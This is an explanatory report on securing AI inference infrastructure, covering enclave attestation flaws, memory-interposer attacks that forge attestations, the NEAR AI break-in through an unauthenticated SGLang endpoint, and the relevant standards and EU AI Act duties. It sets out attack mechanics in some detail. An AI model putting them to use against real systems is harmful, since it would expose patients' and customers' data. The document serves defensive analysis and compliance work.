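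Small mistakes in the checks can make the whole procedure worthless. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, eight of them serious, that the security company Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's system before its launch. The system loaded some settings after taking the measurement, so a malicious insider could have used them to load hostile code without changing the checksum. The attestation also contained no random number from the user, so an attacker who had broken into one enclave could have reused its report on a fake server indefinitely. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fixed 16 issues completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

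Smaller companies may not get this much scrutiny. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software beneath the services of NEAR AI, Phala and Venice, three companies that advertise private inference. Venice's system sent the key for encrypting the model's answer outside the encrypted part of the request. Anyone who controlled Venice's server could have substituted their own key and read the answer, even though the enclave was working properly.

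### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same machine with confidential computing on and off. With well-configured software, turning it on made models answer requests 1–3% more slowly. With unmodified serving software, they were often 30–40% slower. A vendor that needs 100 GPUs without the protection would need about 103 if it loses 3% of their capacity, but about 167 if it loses 40%. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower, because the GPUs exchange much more data and have to encrypt it.

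The large slowdowns come mainly from how the software sends instructions to the GPU. Each separate instruction took about 12 millionths of a second longer with the protection on, and one step of generating text can involve nearly 200 of them. In an artificial test that sent the instructions one at a time, each step took 2.4 times as long with the protection as without it. Sending them as a single prepared bundle reduced the difference to 4%.

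Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which develops confidential computing software, so they have a reason to want the overhead to be low. But they compared equivalent setups and published the results for bad configurations as well as good ones. They assumed the enclave was secure and measured only its overhead.

### Attacks on protected memory

A server's main memory is on modules outside the processor. In 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that defeat the encryption of this memory with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. One group developed WireTap and then extended it to newer memory as TEE.fail, and the other developed Battering RAM.

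| Attack | Memory type | Protection it defeated | Cost of the equipment | What the interposer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Redirects memory addresses |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data |

SGX protects a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is the usual arrangement for AI.

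All three attacks exploit the same weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server processors always encrypt identical data at the same address in the same way. If an address can hold only "yes" or "no", an attacker who has seen the encrypted form of each can recognise them later without finding the key. Battering RAM also makes two addresses point to the same place in memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the interposer behaves normally at first and later redirects addresses, which lets the attacker corrupt protected memory or restore old contents.

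In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used the repeated patterns to steal the key an Intel machine uses to sign attestations, its proof of what hardware and software it is running. When the processor signs something, it looks up entries in a table, and which entries it looks up depends on the secret key. The researchers recorded the encrypted lookups, matched them to the table and worked out the key from a single signature. They could then sign an attestation for any software on any machine. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own and ran AI software without any protection. The hospital's software would have accepted such a machine and sent it the letter.

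According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker needs physical access to the server, and TEE.fail also requires control of its operating system. That post describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at a company that uses enclaves, gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and under 45 for WireTap.

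Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand this kind of access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new work does not change that position, and AMD plans no firmware update. SecurityWeek reports that Intel pointed to a memory-encryption feature on some processors as extra protection against Battering RAM, and urged customers to guard their machines. Software can't fix the weakness, because the encryption is built into the processor. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that the server chips lack this so that they can protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

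The makers' answer is reasonable for a machine in a large data centre, where a stranger with an interposer would have to get past guards and cameras. It is much less reassuring when the customer wants protection from the machine's owner. One of the sellers Dragos traced was working from a home connection in France. A seller like that could take their time opening up a server and then forge its attestations.

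Customers therefore need to know where a machine is as well as what it runs. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a confidential machine sits in a real data centre. Intel has designed a signed statement in which a cloud company confirms that it controls a particular processor. Both help, but they bring back some of the trust in the operator that confidential computing was supposed to remove. For example, a hospital that uses enclaves at a large cloud company no longer has to trust every administrator with a login, but it still has to trust the company to keep intruders away from the hardware.

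Attackers don't always need physical access either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. The engineer's essay also considers the possibility that a court or government agency could secretly order a cloud company to help, in which case nobody would have to touch a memory module.

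### The NEAR AI break-in

NEAR AI sells access to models in enclaves. In November 2026, an intruder got into one of its enclaves without defeating the hardware. Miller and NEAR AI together give the following account:

1. NEAR AI ran its models with SGLang, an open-source inference server. SGLang has a control function for replacing a model's weights while the server is running. The function can turn the data it receives into running code, so it is supposed to require an administrator's password. NEAR AI had not set one.
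2. NEAR AI's own proxy, which decrypts requests and passes them to SGLang, should have kept outsiders away from SGLang's control functions. A flaw in the proxy let an outside request through.
3. Between 6 and 8 November, the intruder used this route to run malicious code on an inference server, inside the enclave.
4. The code was now in the one place where customers' prompts are readable. On 8 November, the intruder could have watched every request on that server, including those in confidential mode.
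5. The intruder then moved into other systems and downloaded the account details of about 100 users. They also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that did not use enclaves. The keys of two customers were exposed in logs.

Attestation would not have warned the customers. The processor measures software when it loads, and this server had loaded the software that NEAR AI had published, including its flaws. The company later explained that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the enclave.

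Publishing the code nearly prevented the break-in. Reviewers at teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, noted in August that SGLang's control functions needed no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. They missed the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. There were other warnings about SGLang. In May, *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, reported that no fix was available and that the maintainers had not responded. CERT/CC later listed six more flaws, including one that let a stranger run code through the function for loading an adapter.

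NEAR AI cut off the intruder's access, replaced its credentials, and fixed the flaw on all its servers. It found no sign that the intruder had opened stored conversations from Private Chat, an older product. But The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI* (2026) points out that NEAR AI has not given the flaw's catalogue number or said whether it contacted everyone whose requests passed through the server on 8 November. The browser maker Brave runs some of its assistant's chats at NEAR AI, and it isn't known whether the server handled any of them.

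Phala's customers lost the protection in two other ways. In June, an attacker used a flaw in Phala's management interface to add a script to customers' confidential machines. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) warned that the script may have read passwords and keys after the machines decrypted them. A customer noticed the attack before Phala's monitoring detected it. In the November break-in that Dragos detected, Phala's server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. Miller thinks the enclave would have stopped the intruder if Phala had used it properly.

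### Defences that don't need special hardware

The other main defences are older and mostly cheaper. None of them hides data from a server's operator unless the hospital runs the server itself, but several would have limited the NEAR AI break-in.

| Defence | Property it mainly protects | Main cost | What the hospital must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed models and packages | Integrity | Guarding the signing keys | Whoever signs |
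| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Confidentiality and integrity | Engineering time | The service that issues them |
| Network separation | All three, in part | Setting up and maintaining the rules | The firewall or proxy |
| Running the model in the hospital | Confidentiality | Machines and staff | Its own network, the libraries and the chips |
| A second supplier | Availability, and integrity if it compares results | Up to twice the fees | Both suppliers with its data |
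| A manual fallback | Availability | Staff time and slower work | Its own archive and worklist |

A digital signature lets a server check that a file is the one its publisher approved. The vendor computes a checksum of the finished model and signs it with a secret key. Before loading the model, the inference server computes the checksum again and checks the signature. If an intruder has replaced the weights in storage, the server does not load them. The hospital loses the service for a while but avoids using a model that misses bleeds without anyone noticing. The check takes little time, since a server that reads two gigabytes a second can read a 140-gigabyte model in 70 seconds.

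A file with a valid signature can still be unsafe. CERT/CC describes a flaw through which a malicious model could run code on an SGLang server, and the model's author could have signed that model. A signature also doesn't help if the attacker has the signing key. Developers should therefore keep the key away from the account that publishes releases. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over that account, as happened with LiteLLM, can sign whatever they upload. The server also checks the file only when loading it, so it would not detect bits flipped in GPU memory afterwards.

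Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. A key that expires after an hour would have been useless to the thieves in Dragos's test who waited several hours before trying one. But the attackers who targeted Pillar Security's decoys needed only about nine minutes, and an intruder who is still on the machine can collect the next key. Limiting what each key allows helps in both cases. The vendor's inference server, for example, has to read the model file but doesn't need to delete scans or create users. The drawback of short-lived credentials is that every program depends on the service that issues them, so if that service is down for more than an hour, everything could stop.

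Network separation means that a machine can reach only the machines it needs. It is especially valuable when no fix is available. Only someone with network access to SGLang could exploit the flaws CERT/CC reported in May. NEAR AI could have put SGLang's control functions on a network that customers' requests never enter, instead of relying on a proxy to filter those requests. A second barrier between the inference servers and the account systems might have kept the intruder from the 100 users' details, though not from the prompts on the first server. Separation is tedious to maintain, because each new feature may need a new connection, and an engineer in a hurry may allow more access than the feature requires.

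### Running the model in the hospital

The hospital can avoid an outside operator by running the drafting assistant on its own machines. The Chinese edition of anoni.net's report, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), cites Dragos's estimate that a complete machine costs at least $6,950. But Dragos thinks that, for most teams, running their own machine is worthwhile only for their most sensitive work. A busy hospital would need a larger machine and a spare.

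Patients' letters then stay in the building as long as the staff configure the software correctly. Ollama, for instance, can run a model locally, but its cloud mode sends prompts elsewhere.

Patient data may become less safe if the hospital installs updates and watches for intruders less well than the vendor did. Running the AI system locally makes most sense for a hospital that already runs its image archive well and has staff on duty at night. A small clinic may get better protection from a large cloud company, with or without enclaves.

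### A second supplier and a manual fallback

A second vendor improves availability a great deal if the two really are separate. In the earlier example, five services that were each up 99.9% of the time caused about 44 hours of downtime a year. One was the hospital's internet connection, and the other four belonged to the vendor or its suppliers. If a second vendor has four equally reliable services that fail independently of the first vendor's, both vendors will be down together for only about eight minutes a year. Total downtime falls to about nine hours, nearly all of it from the internet connection, which the second vendor does not duplicate.

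Separate vendors may share a supplier without the hospital knowing. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a single breach at the AI hosting company Fireworks that affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. The breach would probably also have affected two scan vendors that both rented from Fireworks. The hospital should ask each vendor where it runs its models before paying for both.

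A second supplier can also reveal tampering if the hospital sends each scan to both and compares the answers. The engineer's essay observes that a single honest operator is then enough to expose a false result. This works best when both run the same model, because different models often disagree for innocent reasons. If each of two models is wrong on 5% of scans, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on

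2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%

of scans, and a few altered results would be lost among the false alarms. A second supplier also means another copy of the scans that can leak. Cryptographic methods can split the data so that no single operator sees all of it, but they are slow and send a lot of extra traffic.

A manual fallback is a way of working without the AI system. For the scan service, this means reading scans in order of arrival, and for the drafting assistant, writing reports from scratch. How much a hospital loses by falling back depends on how much the AI was helping. The loss would be far greater where the scan service had cut detection of a brain bleed from hours to minutes than where it had saved four minutes. Staff may also be out of practice or find that the report templates are available only through the assistant. The best way to discover such problems is to switch the service off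 for a few hours on a quiet day, with a radiologist ready to pick out urgent cases by hand.

The fallback is useful against manipulation as well as outages, because the first response to a break-in is often to turn something off. NEAR AI took Private Chat offline, and Phala stopped every affected machine. A hospital that suspects somebody has altered its scan results must also decide whether to switch the service off, probably before it has proof. Unless its staff have practised working without the service, it may have to keep using results it no longer trusts while the vendor investigates.

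## What do security standards ask of AI infrastructure?

The hospital can't inspect the vendor's servers, so it will probably ask which security standards the vendor follows. The answer may be less informative than it seems, because standards differ in what they require, who has to follow them and how compliance is checked.

The best-known security standard is ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. An organisation that follows it lists its risks, chooses measures against them and regularly reviews whether they work. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation, but the certificate covers only the scope that the organisation chooses. A vendor could hold one that covers its office network but not the servers that process scans. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) has a similar purpose but no certificate. It lists 106 outcomes in six groups (govern,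 identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and lets organisations decide how to achieve them.

Newer documents on AI add to this ordinary security. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which applies the CSF to AI, assumes that an organisation already has a security programme. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the measures that AI systems need will largely be similar to those for any other software. That fits the break-ins of 2026, most of which relied on ordinary weaknesses. Because the AI documents build on basic security, a small vendor that lacks it won't get it from them alone.

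| Document | State in December 2026 | Who has to follow it | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Published, 2022 edition | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | An outside auditor can certify the organisation |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Published, version 2.0 | Voluntary for companies | Mostly self-assessment |
| UK code of practice on AI security | Published in January 2025 | Voluntary | Mostly self-assessment |
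| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted in December 2025 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | A companion document explains how to assess a system |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Voluntary | Mostly self-assessment |
| NIST control overlays for AI | Outline of the first volumes | Nobody yet | Assessors can use NIST's existing procedures |

### The European standard and the UK code behind it

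EN 304 223 is an AI cyber security standard from ETSI, a European standards organisation. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains that it builds on the UK government's voluntary code and on earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies. ETSI first published a version as a technical specification in April 2025, with 13 principles and 72 items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. The European standard has the same number of each.

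ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The deadline does not bind companies. Estonia's listing of the standard has "None" under directives or regulations, so a company that follows it is not presumed to comply with the EU AI Act. A separate draft, prEN 18282, is meant to provide that presumption for the Act's cybersecurity requirements.

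ETSI's documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Of the standard's 72 items, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should".

The duties also depend on an organisation's role. ETSI defines developers as those who create or adapt a model or system, system operators as those who deploy or maintain it, and data custodians as those who control permissions for its data. One organisation can have several roles. The scan vendor is both a developer and a system operator. The hospital is a system operator because it builds the service into its own systems, and a data custodian because it decides who may use the scans.

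The infrastructure provisions cover several weaknesses that attackers have exploited. Developers must tune models in a separate environment with only the permissions needed. If the vendor had run the vulnerable version of LLaMA-Factory in such an environment, the attacker's code would have been less able to reach the live service, although it might still have tampered with the next release. Developers who offer a model through an API must protect it, for example by limiting how often customers can call it. Developers and operators must also publish a policy for reporting flaws, and create, test and maintain plans for incidents and recovery.

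The provision on access control is weak if read literally. It requires organisations to evaluate their access controls and "identify appropriate measures" for securing APIs, models and data, but not to implement those measures. NEAR AI, for example, had not set the administrator's password on its inference server. The provision would have required the company only to identify a password as an appropriate measure, though an assessor would presumably expect the company to set one too.

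The standard requires developers and operators to follow "secure software supply chain processes" but does not spell out what these are. An operator who chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured component must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add safeguards. Operators and developers must also repeat evaluations on released models they plan to use, and operators must tell users before updating a model. None of these rules specifically requires developers to pin their libraries to specific versions, a practice that would have protected many users from the malicious LiteLLM releases.

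The monitoring rules have a larger gap. Operators must log what users and the system do, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse the logs, so an operator could meet the requirement without ever reading them. Developers must provide security updates "where possible", but ETSI sets no deadline, whereas Britain's NCSC now advises organisations to install fixes within hours.

When an organisation retires a model or system, it must involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and settings. For the hospital, this mainly concerns the vendor's copies of its scans. The rule might not cover a forgotten store of test data from a service still in use, such as the one that leaked prompts from Together AI's customers.

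Words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate" make the standard hard to test, since two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same server. ETSI refers readers to two companion documents, TR 104 128 for examples of how to implement the provisions and TS 104 216 for how to evaluate a system against them. But general wording also lets the same standard suit both a hospital's drafting assistant and a factory's failure-prediction system. A list of specific programs and settings would probably be out of date within a year.

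### NIST's three focus areas

NIST calls a document that applies the CSF to a shared interest a "community profile", and NIST has written others for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. The Cyber AI Profile goes through the CSF's 106 outcomes and considers each one from three angles:

- **Secure** covers the protection of AI systems, including their data, supply chains and machine-learning infrastructure. For the scan vendor, this includes the inference server and the stored weights.
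- **Defend** covers the use of AI in an organisation's own defence, for example to sort security alerts by urgency.
- **Thwart** covers preparation for attackers who use AI, such as training the hospital's staff to recognise convincing fake messages.

Only the first focus area is mainly about securing AI infrastructure. The other two would also matter to organisations that don't run models themselves.

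NIST released the preliminary draft of the profile on 16 December 2025 and planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but the December version still appears to be the newest public text. In August 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) summarised suggestions for the next draft, including requests for consistent terms and practical examples.

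The control overlays are meant to be more practical. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security measures, called controls, that US federal agencies choose from. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* records that the project changed its name in October 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The newest text, an outline from January 2026, still uses the old name. NIST (2026) planned drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June and final versions of all five in 2027, if resources allow. The October page lists neither draft, so the project seems to be late.

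### From an outcome to a concrete control

The rule of least privilege shows how the documents fit together. It means giving each person or program only the permissions it needs.

1. Outcome PR.AA-05 in the CSF is that an organisation sets, enforces and reviews access permissions according to least privilege. This applies to any computer system.
2. For AI, Megas and colleagues add that AI systems need their own permissions, separate from those of other users and programs. They give the outcome the highest priority under Secure and Thwart and the middle one under Defend.
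3. The profile links the outcome to 12 controls in SP 800-53. One of them is AC-06, "Least Privilege".
4. The overlay outline explains what AC-06 could mean for a model that makes predictions. Organisations should consider giving the training process, the inference service and the monitoring program separate identities, and limiting each one to particular data, model files and machines.
5. The scan vendor could therefore create an account for its inference server that can read one model file, receive scans and write results, and do nothing else.
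6. An assessor could check the account's settings, then log in as the inference server and try to delete a test scan. The attempt should fail.

An intruder who took over the inference server would still see the scans passing through it, but could not use its account to alter the stored weights or empty the archive.

The outline makes few changes to the original controls. It works through 11 examples, five of which belong to the set that NIST recommends for systems of moderate importance and assumes organisations have already implemented. The outline adds an explanation of how each of the 11 controls applies to AI, and for one it also suggests when to scan for flaws, but it doesn't change the wording of any requirement. It is incomplete and lists nearly 50 further controls that NIST may include, but so far it supports NIST's view that securing AI is mostly ordinary security applied to new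 components.

The first overlay covers predictive models, which would include the one that sorts scans. A later volume on generative AI would cover the drafting assistant, and another on agents would cover an assistant that can order examinations. Attack methods may also change before NIST finishes. The outline links its controls to attacks in the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of that taxonomy, which focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

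### Objections to the NIST profile

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the preliminary draft. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) summarises the main complaints, many of which concerned the three priority levels. Commenters found the definitions unclear and could not tell how NIST had assigned outcomes to levels.

The treatment of logins supports their complaint. Outcome PR.AA-03, which requires organisations to authenticate users, services and hardware, has the lowest of the three priority levels under Secure. Yet most of the Ollama servers that Hou and colleagues sampled answered requests without a login. Megas and colleagues call the lowest level "foundational" and warn that it doesn't mean unimportant, but a busy engineer who sees a 3 next to an outcome may well leave it until last.

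One option was to add a fourth priority level for measures that should come before everything else. NIST prefers to remove the priorities altogether. It argues that a hospital and a shop have different needs, and that priorities could conflict with those in other profiles and would soon be out of date. An organisation might also struggle to get money for an essential measure if the profile had given it a low priority. These are good reasons not to give everyone the same detailed ranking, but a small vendor with one security engineer would still benefit from a short list of first steps. Requiring a login on every inference server would be a strong candidate.

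Other commenters objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft uses wherever it has nothing specific to add about AI. Some thought the phrase obscured real differences, such as the risk of prompt attacks, and one suggestion was to agree on minimum standards for monitoring data, agents' permissions and recovery tests. Others worried that in regulated fields, where "standard practices" may already include legal duties, the phrase could seem to create a second set.

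NIST wants to replace it with a statement that the agency identified no AI-specific considerations for the security programme. As an example, NIST says that encrypting stored weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. It also considered a longer version that would remind organisations to apply existing safeguards to AI components and their connections, but prefers the shorter one. The new wording would be clearer but would not set the minimum standards that some commenters wanted.

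Companies are not required to follow either the profile or ETSI's standard. A voluntary standard can still become binding if customers write it into contracts, or if a government later requires it once companies have tried it. A single hospital may have little power to change a large vendor's contract, but a group of hospitals buying together would have more.

### Protecting the weights of frontier models

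General standards apply to small vendors as well as to the companies that train the most capable models, whose weights a foreign state might try to steal. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for these companies, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional attackers who look for easy targets |
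| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND warned that protection against the most capable attackers would need much more investment over the following years.

Developers have since used similar ideas in their own policies. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended protection at RAND's levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do. This recommendation was a goal and does not show which level the company had reached. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had adopted stronger protection for the model's weights, but its policy did not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company.

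One of Anthropic's measures was to limit how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model takes up 140 gigabytes and the limit is one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 39 hours to copy it through that connection, which gives the company time to notice. The method works because weights are so large, so it would do little to protect a password or a patient's report, which takes less than a second to copy.

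California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes such policies partly enforceable. Large frontier developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights against theft and tampering, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow their framework. The law does not set a minimum level of protection, so a company that promises less has weaker obligations. A theft of weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, although a company might not learn for years what a thief has done with the weights.

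The White House commitments of 29 September 2026 are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Outside auditors could test claims that the public cannot now verify. But minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work without a common standard.

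Securing a model's weights also does not guarantee that its customers are well protected. A company could reach RAND's fourth security level and still leak customers' prompts through a third-party gateway. Most states have little interest in the scan vendor's model, so patient data probably deserves more of the vendor's security budget than the model does.

### What the hospital can check for itself

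Suppose the hospital decides to follow EN 304 223 for the scan service and asks an assessor to examine each layer. The hospital has good evidence for its own systems and archive, but for much of the rest it depends on what the vendor tells it.

| Layer | Relevant provisions of the standard | What the hospital can show |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and firmware | Only general rules on risk | Nothing directly |
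| Hosts and containers | A separate environment for tuning models | The vendor's statement |
| Cloud account and credentials | Access controls, and a recommendation that cloud contracts support compliance | How it guards its own key, and the vendor's statement for the rest |
| Inference server and gateway | Protection of the API, and logs of activity | The vendor's statement |
| Libraries and model files | Supply-chain processes, and checksums for model components that a developer hands on | The vendor's statement |
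| Data stores | Protection against unauthorised access, and deletion at the end | Its own archive, but not the vendor's copies |
| Outside suppliers | A due-diligence check on each provider | That it asked questions, but not that the answers were true |
| The hospital's own systems | Limited permissions for the AI system, staff training, and a tested recovery plan | Nearly everything |

A developer must publish checksums for the model components it makes available to others, so that recipients can verify the files. The scan vendor can use them to check the open model it started from, but the hospital receives only results and so has no file to check.

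The hospital can comply with the rules on suppliers even if its vendor's security is poor. ETSI requires the hospital to carry out a due-diligence assessment of an outside provider, but only recommends making sure that the provider follows the standard. It also says the hospital "should" get assurance that anyone else responsible for a security risk can deal with it. The hospital might meet the requirement by sending the vendor a questionnaire and filing the answers, even if unauthorized people could access the vendor's inference server.

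The hospital can get better evidence before signing the contract. If the vendor has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the hospital should check that its scope includes the inference servers and the cloud account. The standard also recommends that developers use independent security testers and share the findings with operators, and the hospital can write both requirements into the contract. Even a recent test report describes only the system as it was when tested, so the contract should require a new one after major changes.

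If the hospital ran the model itself, it could check the files against the developer's checksums and show an assessor its own logs, accounts and network rules. It would also have to meet many of the requirements that now apply to the vendor.

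## What does EU law require of high-risk AI systems?

The hospital can refuse to buy from a vendor with poor security but can't order it to improve, whereas EU law can require improvements. Under the AI Act, a provider may sell a high-risk AI system only if it meets certain requirements, including the security requirements in Article 15. As of December 2026, these requirements are law but do not apply yet.

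### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6(1) sets out one way an AI system can be high-risk. The system must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an independent body to assess the product. Medical devices and toys are examples. The scan service would probably be high-risk as a medical device.

A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview mentions software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow clerical task, but the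 provider must document its reasoning.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the product route. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A vendor might say that a tool that reorders scans only saves radiologists time, but its failure could leave a patient with a brain bleed waiting, so it would probably still count as a safety component.

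The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit Article 15 and other requirements for medical devices and similar products where their own safety laws protect people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, so the scan vendor can't yet know exactly which rules it will face.

### When the rules start to apply

The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates.

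| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | The Act's requirements for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Most systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply to them are exempt until the provider significantly changes their design. The exemption also covers new copies of the same design. If the vendor installs the scan service at its first hospital in May 2028, it can keep selling the same design to other hospitals after August without meeting Article 15. If the vendor intended the service for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, the exemption ends in 2030.

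It isn't clear whether a change of infrastructure, such as moving to a different inference server, would count as a significant change in design. A vendor that wants to keep its exemption has a reason to argue that it wouldn't, or to delay the move. Other laws still apply to exempt systems, so the vendor can't ignore security.

### What Article 15 requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that robustness here concerns accidents, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate attacks. The hospital would see the same empty results list whether a power failure stopped the scan service or somebody stopped it by repeatedly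 crashing the GPU, but the first is a matter of robustness and the second is a matter of cybersecurity.

EU law requires more resilience against accidents than against attacks. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and providers must take both technical and organisational measures. Against attacks, systems only have to be "resilient", with technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that lawmakers chose a slightly lower bar for attacks because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own mistakes.

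Backup and fail-safe plans are optional under Article 15, which lists them as one way a provider "may" achieve robustness. A vendor with a single inference server therefore isn't automatically in breach, but it would have to show that it had made the service resilient in some other way, which could be hard if the server often fails.

For attacks, the article starts with a general rule. A high-risk system must resist attempts by outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting "system vulnerabilities". It then turns to weaknesses specific to AI. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five things:

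- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates components that somebody else has already trained
- inputs designed to mislead the model
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws.

The appropriate level of security depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act accepts that some risk will remain. This probably makes the duty more demanding for ordinary security than for AI-specific security. Protecting servers with passwords has been normal practice for decades, so a vendor would struggle to defend an inference server without one. Nobody can make a complex model resist every misleading image, so a vendor whose model fails against a new kind has a much better excuse.

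Theft alone fits the wording of Article 15 less well. Someone who copies radiology reports from a server's memory hasn't changed the system's use, outputs or performance, and the article mentions confidentiality only in its list of AI-specific weaknesses. Nolte and colleagues nevertheless read the article as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability, including against unauthorised access and theft of model weights. How Article 15 is read may matter little for the reports, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, separately requires organisations to secure personal data. It matters more for model weights and cloud keys, which are usually not personal data.

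### Does the duty include the infrastructure?

Recital 76 addresses infrastructure more directly than Article 15, which doesn't mention servers, cloud accounts or suppliers. The recital, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that attackers can exploit a system's AI-specific assets, its other digital assets or the underlying information and communication technology (ICT) infrastructure. Providers should therefore take suitable measures, "also taking into account as appropriate the underlying ICT infrastructure".

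A recital explains why lawmakers wrote a law and creates no duties by itself. An authority could penalise the scan vendor for breaching an article, but not for ignoring Recital 76. However, *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that authorities and courts use recitals to interpret articles. Recital 76 therefore matters where Article 15 is unclear, as it is on the meaning of "system vulnerabilities".

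There is a good argument that the phrase includes weaknesses in the infrastructure. Nolte and colleagues treat AI-specific vulnerabilities as a subset of system vulnerabilities, which makes little sense unless system vulnerabilities also include ordinary ones. A vendor could reply that the recital distinguishes the AI system from the infrastructure underneath it, and that "as appropriate" leaves the vendor some choice.

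The vendor's reply is fairly convincing for the firmware of a cloud company's machines, because the vendor can influence it only by choosing another supplier or type of machine. The reply is much weaker for the inference server, the libraries and the credentials, which the vendor selects and configures. If an intruder altered scan results through an inference server with no password, a court would probably find that the intruder had exploited a vulnerability of the system.

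*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that the security requirement applies to the whole AI system, not to the model or any other part alone. The report analysed the Commission's original proposal, but its argument still holds because the final article also applies the requirement to systems.

The Joint Research Centre recommends starting with a security risk assessment that follows the system's design. For the scan service, it could go like this:

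1. The vendor maps the route of a scan from the hospital's archive through the gateway and inference server to the worklist, together with the stored weights and all the credentials.
2. For each part, it works out what an attacker could do there and how this could harm a patient.
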